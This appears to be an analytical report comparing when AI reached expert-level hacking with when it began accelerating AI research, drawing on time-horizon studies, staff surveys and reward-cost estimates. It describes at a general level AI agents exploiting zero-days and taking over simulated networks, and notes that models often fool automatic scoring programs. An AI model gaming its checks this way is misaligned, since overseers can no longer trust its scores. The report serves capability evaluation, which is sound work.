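The next step is from software research to the people doing it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that makes them faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, using what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, in which the inputs multiply each other. With equal weights, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute doesn't change, then

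software speed-up = √(labour uplift), so labour uplift = (software speed-up)²

Squaring 2 to 3 gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra then corrects for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power kept progress steady despite this. A company progressing twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, while its human workforce grows at roughly the old rate. AI therefore has to provide a growing uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift is about 10 after several months at that pace.

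Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often get in one another's way. Anthropic probably could not have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the starting acceleration. The table applies the first two steps of Cotra's method to three starting values, with c/s between 0.5 and 1 and no correction for ideas getting harder to find. The starting value of 1.7 is METR's main estimate after removing the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes.

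| Overall acceleration due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |

The assumption about experiment compute matters just as much. Greenblatt guesses that a threefold uplift speeds up progress 1.6 times and a tenfold uplift 3.2 times, which implies that doubling the pace takes an uplift of between four and five. Greenblatt gives software a smaller share of overall progress than Cotra does, which should raise the uplift needed, but also assumes that a shortage of computing power holds researchers back much less. Neither has direct measurements of this effect. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore best read as a rough estimate that could easily be off by a factor of two, though even a fivefold uplift would dramatically change how fast researchers work.

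### Asking the staff

Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average in October that the best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR rightly considered this very loose evidence.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of staff surveys when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used a survey as part of its argument that its models were not close to automating research. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". By the same standard, an emoji poll isn't strong evidence that AI does a great deal of research.

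People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the tools made the developers about 20% slower. The developers thought they had been about 20% faster.

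That trial used much weaker models, and it has been hard to repeat. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the developers who refused were likely the ones AI helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken. These problems have made the best method for checking self-reports harder to use.

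A speedup can overstate the benefit even when it is reported accurately. Someone who writes a report in a third of the time may spend the time saved on unnecessary charts. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median participant reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gave tentative reasons to think that even these answers were too high.

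Anthropic has also claimed, more formally, that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what this could mean. One straightforward reading is a fourfold labour uplift across the whole job, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood's author considers an uplift that large very unlikely, but was writing about an earlier model, and METR's later finding makes a large uplift more believable than it was then.

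### What eight times as much code is worth

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A METR researcher has used this increase to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work overall.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, reading and planning experiments, and AI helps only with the coding. If the two kinds of work combine as labour and compute do in Cotra's model, the researchers' total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under Cotra's assumptions, that would make software research about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April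 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace.

One objection is that coding may not be what limits research. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, and coding takes half the time, Amdahl's law means that even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output. The METR researcher replies that nobody would then write eight times as much code, because most of it would be useless. That is a good reply if people spend their time sensibly, but it is less convincing if they write extra code because it has become easy and enjoyable, or because their employer tracks how much they write.

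The other problem is that a line of code may be less useful than it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and half of it is barely useful, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7, and the uplift to 1.6. Others at METR disagree with their colleague partly for this reason. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than writing code, and it describes the spring of 2026, before Anthropic had the models its staff were using in October. The uplift could have been two or three in the spring and considerably larger by the autumn, but the code figures don't show that it grew.

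### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published much more of its internal data than Anthropic, although its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives no overall figure for how much its research has sped up. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

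These figures measure how much AI work researchers use, not how much it achieves. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone. A drop in demand for colleagues' help is more telling. During 2026, attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for troubleshooting failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers were apparently getting answers from AI that they used to get from other people.

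OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some of the engineering is therefore still too hard for AI, so it lacks more than a scientist's judgement.

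*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the new OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares the models' 80% time horizon inside each company, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, with the horizon their benchmark scores would predict. The prediction is 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This implies that the horizon on real work is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

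Agents can have these horizons and still complete nearly half of tasks that take hours if their success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's benchmark tasks, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, whereas at OpenAI it seems to be less than a tenth. So agents fail fairly often even on short requests, probably because real requests are vague, depend on unwritten knowledge or turn out to be impossible. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and may give them harder ones as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

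Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a description of a researcher's working day. It is a weaker argument against METR's finding at Anthropic, because an assistant that fails at a fifth of short tasks can still speed up research a great deal if its failures are easy to spot and it can try again at once. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which has published less than its competitors. Anthropic could be ahead of them, and outsiders have no good way to check.

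### How far up the research ladder

AI has clearly reached the first rung, which is writing most of the code at an AI company. It has very probably also reached the second, which is measurably speeding up progress, at least at Anthropic. Disputing the second claim requires favoring the lowest of METR's estimates and also assuming that METR misread the evidence it could not publish.

Current estimates are too close to the third rung, a doubling of the pace of progress, to tell whether AI research has reached it. METR's central estimate of the overall speedup is about 2x, but its estimate of AI's contribution implies a speedup closer to 1.7x, and both figures apply only to well-specified tasks. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the company's own threshold for a doubling due to AI. Around the same time, Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet"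 that threshold.

AI has not yet replaced research staff. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still only a tiny share of what agents write, and people decide which ideas to pursue and which results to build on.

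## Which came first, and does the answer depend on the measure?

Expert-level AI hacking came after AI was writing most of Anthropic's code but before AI could replace a research staff. It is less clear whether hacking came before or after the research milestones between those two. The table below compares the dates for the two ladders. Some dates are ranges because companies announce an ability some time after a model acquires it, or because outsiders can only estimate when it appeared.

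| Hacking milestone | When | Research milestone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves exercises | Beginner tasks by 2024, expert-level tasks from about April 2025 | Writes most of the code at an AI company | Late 2025, at Anthropic |
| Completes an attack on a cyber range | April 2026 | Measurably accelerates AI progress | Between October 2025 and October 2026, at Anthropic |
| Finds and exploits zero-days in hardened systems | April to September 2026 | Doubles the pace of AI progress | Between July and October 2026 at Anthropic, if at all |
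| Outperforms the best human teams | Not shown | Replaces the research staff | Not reached |

The earliest candidate date for zero-days is April 7, 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos that day as a model that had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. If so, AI was already exploiting hardened software in the same month that it first completed a weakly defended cyber range. But Anthropic was describing its own model, so a cautious reader might prefer September 1, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, because AISI's Zero Energy tests later supported that rating.

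If exercises are the measure, the date when expert-level AI hacking arrives depends on how people use the model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices and technically skilled people struggled with the harder capture-the-flag tasks, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. With the AI agents of April 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of them. The models had improved in the meantime, but agents can also run commands themselves instead of only giving advice, as chatbots do.

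### Sixteen pairings

The table below compares each of four hacking milestones (rows) with each of four research milestones (columns). Each of the sixteen cells shows which field reached its milestone first.

| | Writes most code | Measurable acceleration | Doubled pace | Replaces staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exercises** | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking |
| **Cyber range** | Research | Unclear | Hacking | Hacking |
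| **Zero-days** | Research | Unclear | Overlap, probably hacking | Hacking |
| **Beats best teams** | Research | Research | Research, if the pace has doubled | Neither reached |

The top-left cell is based on beginner exercises. On expert-level exercises, models went from solving none to solving most between April 2025 and April 2026, which overlaps with the period when AI took over most of Anthropic's coding.

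METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role when Anthropic's progress first sped up, so it is hard to date when AI began to accelerate progress measurably. AI's contribution may have become large enough to measure before April 2026 or only after the summer.

The dates are closest when the measures are zero-days and a doubled pace. If Mythos counts as expert-level hacking and the pace doubled only in October, hacking came first by six months. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. If the doubling is dated to July and expert-level hacking to OpenAI's September announcement, research came first by about two months. Hacking probably came first, since Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace, but a lead of a few months is small compared with the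 uncertainty in either date.

The last column is much more certain. Hong (2026) at Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work and reports, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Even forecasters who expect rapid progress think full automation of AI research is still to come. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI systems will probably become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer them to the best human researchers working without AI.

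OpenAI's own ratings also suggest that hacking came first. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released in early 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI said it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model met the cybersecurity threshold, and a company can unintentionally set one threshold lower than another.

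### Time horizons for hacking

Time horizons offer a finer comparison than milestones. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to hacking in a study published in spring 2026. Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024.

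The best result was 3.2 hours, which Lyptus describes as "roughly half a working day" for a professional (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Both of the newest models were above the fitted trend, as 4o4 AI notes in its summary of the newsletter, so hacking ability may already have been doubling faster than every 5.7 months.

AISI ran a separate series with a stricter standard of 80% success and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Its tasks use self-contained set-ups to test individual skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether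 they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

AISI also estimated the 80% doubling time for METR's software tasks over roughly the same period, at 4.2 months. Its estimate for hacking was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model puts that figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. These estimates suggest that the two abilities were growing at about the same rate, but they don't show which one was ahead.

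### Time horizons for software

METR's software horizons also rose quickly. In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

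In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, though some coverage called it a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements.

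| Series | Success rate | Doubling time | Horizon of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking, early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3 hours with 2 million tokens |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | Later models too good to measure precisely |
| METR, software, early 2026 | 50% | About 4 months | About 12 hours |
| METR, software, November 2026 | 50% | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours on new tasks |

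About nine months of model releases separate Lyptus's three-hour figure for hacking from the later 27-hour figure for software, so the two don't show that software is nine times ahead. At Lyptus's doubling time, nine months would raise three hours to about nine, and models have probably improved faster than that. The Zero Energy results can't provide an up-to-date hacking horizon, because AISI didn't establish how long a human would need to break into that network.

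### One model with two answers

A fairer test is to compare the two horizons for a single model. Lyptus and METR both tested GPT-5.3 Codex. AIgazine reported that METR first estimated the model's software horizon at roughly 6.5 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent models' 50% horizons by 10–20%, according to the forum user tdko. A reduction of that size would put GPT-5.3 Codex between 5.2 and 5.9 hours.

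| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Hacking, 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours |
| Software, if the correction lowered it by 10–20% | 5.2 to 5.9 hours |
| Software, METR's first estimate | 6.5 hours |
| Hacking, after re-running failures with 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours |

The model's hacking horizon is about half as long as its software horizon with the smaller budget, and 1.6 to 2 times as long with the larger one. The apparent order of the two abilities therefore depends on how much text Lyptus let the model produce.

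The budget's effect is larger than the gap it is supposed to help measure. Going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is a 3.4-fold increase, or about 1.8 doublings, which equals ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months. The original gap between 3.1 and 6.5 hours was only about one doubling, or six months.

The apparent size of software's lead over hacking also varies by model, which is another reason for caution. Lyptus estimated Claude Opus 4.6's hacking horizon at 3.2 hours, almost level with GPT-5.3 Codex's, while METR estimated its software horizon at about twice Codex's. The software horizon is therefore almost four times the hacking horizon for Opus, but only about twice for Codex. The wide confidence interval for Opus could account for the whole difference.

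### Which budget is fair?

After running a model, METR checks whether it had enough tokens for the tasks, so token limits should have little effect on its software horizons. The re-run showed that Lyptus's 2-million-token budget limited GPT-5.3 Codex, so the 10-million-token result matches METR's method more closely. Even that budget may have been too small. In AISI's cyber range experiments, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

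AISI had a good reason to keep its token budget low, because without the limit the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A fixed budget also makes models from different years easier to compare. The 2.5-million-token limit is therefore useful for measuring how fast hacking ability grows, but poor for deciding whether hacking ability is ahead of software engineering.

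Another problem is that Lyptus used the larger budget only to re-run tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. This gives the model a second chance at tasks it failed by bad luck and keeps the passes it got by good luck, so the new score is too high even if the extra tokens do nothing.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break codes, shows how large this effect can be. It re-ran the model Mythos 5 on every task with sixteen hours instead of two. On the harder set of tasks, 57 failures became successes and 12 successes became failures, so the number of solved tasks rose from 119 to 164. The paper attributes the 12 new failures to chance. Re-running only the original failures would have raised the total to 176 and overstated the gain by about a quarter.

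If chance inflated Lyptus's gain in doublings by the same proportion, the corrected hacking horizon would be about 8 hours, still longer than METR's software estimate. This is only a rough check, because a code-breaking test with a time limit may be more or less noisy than Lyptus's tasks. There is some reason to expect less noise. Luck matters less when repeated attempts usually give the same result, and Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran a model several times on one task, the model always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases.

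The reason a larger time budget helps is also open to argument. *CryptanalysisBench* attributes the gain to building and running attacks, not to new code-breaking ability. Someone measuring a model's understanding might therefore prefer the smaller budget. The larger budget is better for judging what an attacker could do, because an attacker with a working idea can usually let the model finish.

### Whose time counts as the human time?

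A horizon also depends on whose speed it is measured against. If a task takes a leading specialist one hour and an ordinary professional three, a model that can just manage it has a one-hour horizon measured against the specialist and a three-hour horizon measured against the professional.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much this could affect METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise them by 28–47%.

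For GPT-5.3 Codex, the hacking and software horizons differ by a factor of about two, whichever is longer. An error in measuring how long the tasks take humans could therefore change which is longer, even if Lyptus and METR had used identical budgets.

Earlier hacking research had this problem. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found much shorter horizons than METR had found for software. Many of the human times were based on those in Cybench, a collection of hacking competition tasks that records how long the first team to solve each task took. Using the fastest team's time makes a task look short and a model that solves it look weak. When a reader objected that the Cybench times weren't comparable with ordinary completion times, Peters agreed that they might explain much of the gap.

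That study put the best model's horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months, according to Peters's later *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Lyptus's figure of 3.1 hours, for a model released about eight months later, is 31 times as long. Taken literally, the two results imply that hacking ability doubled every seven weeks, much faster than the rate within either study's own data. Most of the jump must come from differences in measurement. Peters gave models a single attempt at each task, which would have lowered the earlier figure.

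*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used human teams in a hacking competition to test how the choice of experts affects the estimated AI horizon. The estimate changed with the share of top teams counted as experts, but stayed within the same order of magnitude. That is reassuring when asking whether models can do minutes or days of work, but less so when comparing hacking and software horizons that are within a factor of two of each other.

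METR's own timings also mix levels of experience, because its contractors for software tasks had more experience on average than those for machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate because METR had too few usable attempts. AISI timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used estimates for the rest.

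### Different tasks and low ceilings

Even with perfect timings, the answer would depend on which tasks are included. METR's suite contains some cybersecurity tasks, so its "software" horizon is partly a hacking horizon. More importantly, comparing hacking with software engineering compares it only with the part of research that is easiest for AI.

METR's November update included a few tasks closer to the rest of a researcher's job. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A model can therefore have a time horizon of many hours on software tasks and still fail at an ordinary research task.

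The gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and real work also seems to be widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts from benchmarks implied. A fair comparison would correct both METR's software horizon and the hacking horizon for this gap, but nobody knows how much a live security team would shorten a model's hacking horizon. Correcting the software horizon alone would therefore not show that hacking came first.

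Another problem is that some tests are too easy to distinguish between highly capable models. AISI's longest hacking task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. A model that could do 100-hour hacking tasks would score nearly the same on this suite as one that could do 20-hour tasks.

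METR had reached a similar limit. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described its expanded suite as nearly saturated in early 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. It has since built longer tasks, which allowed it to report 27 hours. AISI's suite could not have measured hacking ability at 27 hours, however good the model was. A field that gets harder tests first can appear to pull ahead just because its tests can measure higher levels of ability.

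### What a testable claim would specify

To say which came first, we have to choose a milestone from each ladder and decide which models count and how to date them. One testable version of the claim is that, by the end of September 2026, some company had a model that could take over an unfamiliar, hardened network without help in at least half its attempts, while no company had a model that could replace its research staff. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra support the first part if a network that no security team is watching counts. Requiring a live security team would make it a different claim, which has not yet been tested.

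A claim about horizons needs more conditions. The same model should attempt both sets of tasks, and its horizons should be measured at the same success rate. Token budgets should be large enough that more tokens barely help, or spending should be equal relative to what a professional would charge. Testers should re-run successes as well as failures. People of comparable experience should provide the human times, and some tasks should be several times longer than the horizons being compared. Lyptus and METR tested the same model, but the comparison between their results meets only some of these conditions.

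Current horizon estimates are also too imprecise to confirm or rule out a lead of a few months, such as the one hacking may have had over a doubled pace of research. If the estimates of how long hacking and software tasks take humans were each wrong by a factor of 2.3, in opposite directions, they would create a false gap of about 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings. At doubling times of 4 to 5.7 months, that is roughly 10 to 14 months of progress.

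## Why is hacking easier to train than research?

A program can check in seconds whether a hacking attempt worked, but testing a research idea may take days of expensive computation. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so this difference could explain why AI reached expert-level hacking before it could replace a research staff. But developers and AISI have described hacking skill as a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, models could have learned to hack without much training in it.

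### How a program scores a hack

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a family of models on, among other things, real flaws in existing software. Each task gives the model a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a description of one known flaw. The model has to find an input that makes the program fail because of that flaw. Complex programs can crash in dozens of other ways, so a crash alone doesn't prove that the model triggered the right flaw. Xiaomi's scoring program therefore compares the type of error and its location in the code with the original report of the flaw, and the model earns the reward only if both match.

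This check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same answer. Xiaomi rejected two alternatives that were more obvious. Using another language model as a judge gave different results for the same answer from one run to the next. Testing whether the input still crashes the repaired program gives wrong results when the repair was incomplete. So even in hacking, a reliable automatic check takes some design work.

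Other hacking tasks have equally simple checks. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small model to gain full administrative control of a Linux computer, starting from an ordinary user account. The model succeeds if it retrieves a random secret from a file that only the administrator can read. Every attempt starts on a fresh simulated computer, so damage from one attempt can't affect the next.

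Training tasks are also plentiful, because security researchers have spent years recording flaws. Xiaomi got tens of thousands of confirmed flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software. *ExploitGym* (2026), which introduced one of the exploit-writing tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, draws mainly on the same service. Some of the flaws it took from other sources came without an input that triggers them, so the researchers had a Claude model write one and then checked the result by hand. Better models therefore make new exercises easier to produce.

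When records run short, researchers can generate tasks. Normann and colleagues wrote ten generators that each plant one kind of weakness in a simulated computer and vary the names, passwords and file locations. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) converts the write-ups that people publish after solving hacking challenges into simulated attempts for a model to imitate, without running the challenges.

### What it costs to score an idea

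Someone who proposes a better way to train language models usually has to train one to find out whether the idea works. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) calculates what it would cost to use such tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training a model with 486 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, takes about 45 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip). A typical reinforcement learning run might make 100 updates, each using 256 proposals. Testing all 25,600 proposals would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million, or roughly $630 per reward.

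Suppose a developer has $1 million to spend on checking. The table shows what that buys at the price from Lin and colleagues' calculation and at two invented prices, one lower and one higher.

| Cost of one reward | Rewards for $1 million | Updates of 256 rewards each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (invented) | 1,000,000 | About 3,900 |
| $630 (training one small language model) | About 1,600 | About 6 |
| $10,000 (invented) | 100 | Less than half of one |

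At $10,000 per reward, the budget would run out before the first update. A human researcher can learn a great deal from a hundred good experiments, but current reinforcement learning needs far more.

Real hacking rewards can cost less than a dollar. Normann and colleagues estimate that training their model cost about $121. The version they used had completed 300 updates of 80 attempts each, so each attempt cost about half a cent, including the cost of running and updating the model. Larger models cost more to train. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its biggest model, across coding, hacking and other tasks. The run made at least 30 updates of about 25,000 attempts each, so an average attempt cost less than $3.50.

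The compute needed to test a research idea varies widely. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collected the results of 2,653 AI experiments, which used 171,862 GPU-hours in total. The averages below come from five of the paper's nine sets of experiments.

| Kind of experiment | Number | Average GPU-hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Making a finished model run faster | 555 | 16 |
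| Training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch | 480 | 18 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics from another model's answers | 280 | 37 |
| Training a small diffusion model, which writes text by a different method | 661 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, with a 7-billion-parameter model | 149 | 407 |

Even the most expensive of these experiments used a model far smaller than the ones leading companies sell. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a good result can still need a much more expensive test on a larger model. The idea may not even carry over from one small model to another. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a change to the training method looked promising because similar changes had mostly helped other models, but it made the model Nanochat worse. Nanochat's standard recipe already used a version of that method.

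Hacking loses much of its cost advantage when the attacks are long. Checking whether a model has taken over AISI's Zero Energy network is trivial, but the median successful run cost $168 or $429, depending on the model. If a developer trained on such runs, each reward would cost roughly a quarter to two-thirds as much as Lin and colleagues' small training experiments. AISI also took five months to build that one network. So rewards are cheap and plentiful for finding and exploiting single flaws, but not for whole campaigns. The models that solved Zero Energy probably combined skills they had learned on much shorter tasks.

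### Results of training on hacking

An automatic check is useful for training even without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers had two existing models attempt capture-the-flag challenges and kept only the attempts that retrieved the flag. They then trained smaller models on the remaining 486 attempts, which covered 274 challenges.

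Normann and colleagues combined both methods to train a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. It first imitated a larger model's successful attempts, then practised with automatic rewards. They tested it ten times on each of 12 scenarios, using passwords, file locations and other details that had not appeared in training. Given up to 20 rounds of commands, the model succeeded 40.8% of the time before this training, 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger general model, succeeded every time. Imitation produced most of the gain, but it also depended on the automatic check to select the successful attempts.

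Xiaomi ran a cleaner test of reinforcement learning alone. It started with a 9-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate a larger one on a mixture of tasks, then trained a separate version further on each field's tasks. Training on about 1,000 hacking tasks raised the score on Xiaomi's own hacking test from 31.3 to 47.0. The versions for coding, office work and web design gained between 8.3 and 8.4 points on their matching tests, about half as much. This is good evidence that models can learn quickly from hacking rewards that are easy to produce, although hacking had the lowest starting score, and so more room to improve, and each test used the same kinds of task as the training.

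In every field, models can often fool automatic judges. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found exploitable scoring programs in many tasks across five benchmarks. A developer who doesn't fix such faults will reward models for cheating.

### Results of training on research

Xiaomi treated research differently from hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* lists scientific research among the fields where a model's work is hard to check during training. For open-ended tasks without reliable rewards, Xiaomi trained a separate teacher model on written demonstrations and had the main model learn from it.

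Other groups have tried reinforcement learning on the engineering side of research, where a score exists but takes time to compute. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, 2026) started with tasks from machine learning competitions. Running a model's code on these tasks took 196 seconds on average because the datasets were large, and a single attempt can involve many runs. The researchers used AI agents to turn 60 competition tasks into 848 synthetic ones with 50 to 200 training examples each, which cut the average run to 14 seconds.

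They trained three models on the synthetic tasks and tested them on 22 real competitions. The number of competitions with medal-winning scores rose from three to five for the smallest model, from four to five for the middle one and from three to six for the largest. These gains are encouraging but small, and the largest model had already reached five by imitating Claude's attempts at the original 60 tasks.

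Two earlier papers also found that models can learn from this kind of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a trained 3-billion-parameter model got the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks, ahead of much larger models without the training. *ML-Agent* (2025) varied the number of training tasks, and performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by about 3% with three tasks, 6% with six and 16% with nine. But even nine tasks is very few compared with the tens of thousands of software flaws available to Xiaomi.

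Competitions supply the question and the score, so they don't train a model to choose a research direction. Training models to come up with research ideas has had weaker results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that takes an idea in plain words, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. In one set of tasks, the ideas are for improving the training of a 124-million-parameter language model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports an attempt to use scores like these as training rewards. Testing each idea for the small language model took eight GPUs, so one batch needed 1,024 GPUs.

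The average score rose during training, but the best score did not. This is a serious shortcoming for research, where one excellent idea is worth more than a hundred adequate ones. Ideas whose code failed to run scored zero, so the average could have risen simply because the model learned to propose ideas that were easier to program.

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the number of experiments they had to run by predicting the results. They gave a language model the records of 100 past experiments and had it estimate how much each new proposal would help. They used these estimates as rewards to train a second model to write proposals. From time to time, they ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records.

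They then tested the trained model's proposals with real experiments. On conventional language models, its proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. In direct comparisons where GPT-6-sol could read the records of 300 past experiments, the trained model beat it only 52% of the time on conventional models, but 72% of the time on diffusion models.

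Without new results from real experiments, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns high rewards, including bad ideas that the predictor overrates. Prediction can therefore make research rewards much cheaper, but a developer still has to run some real experiments.

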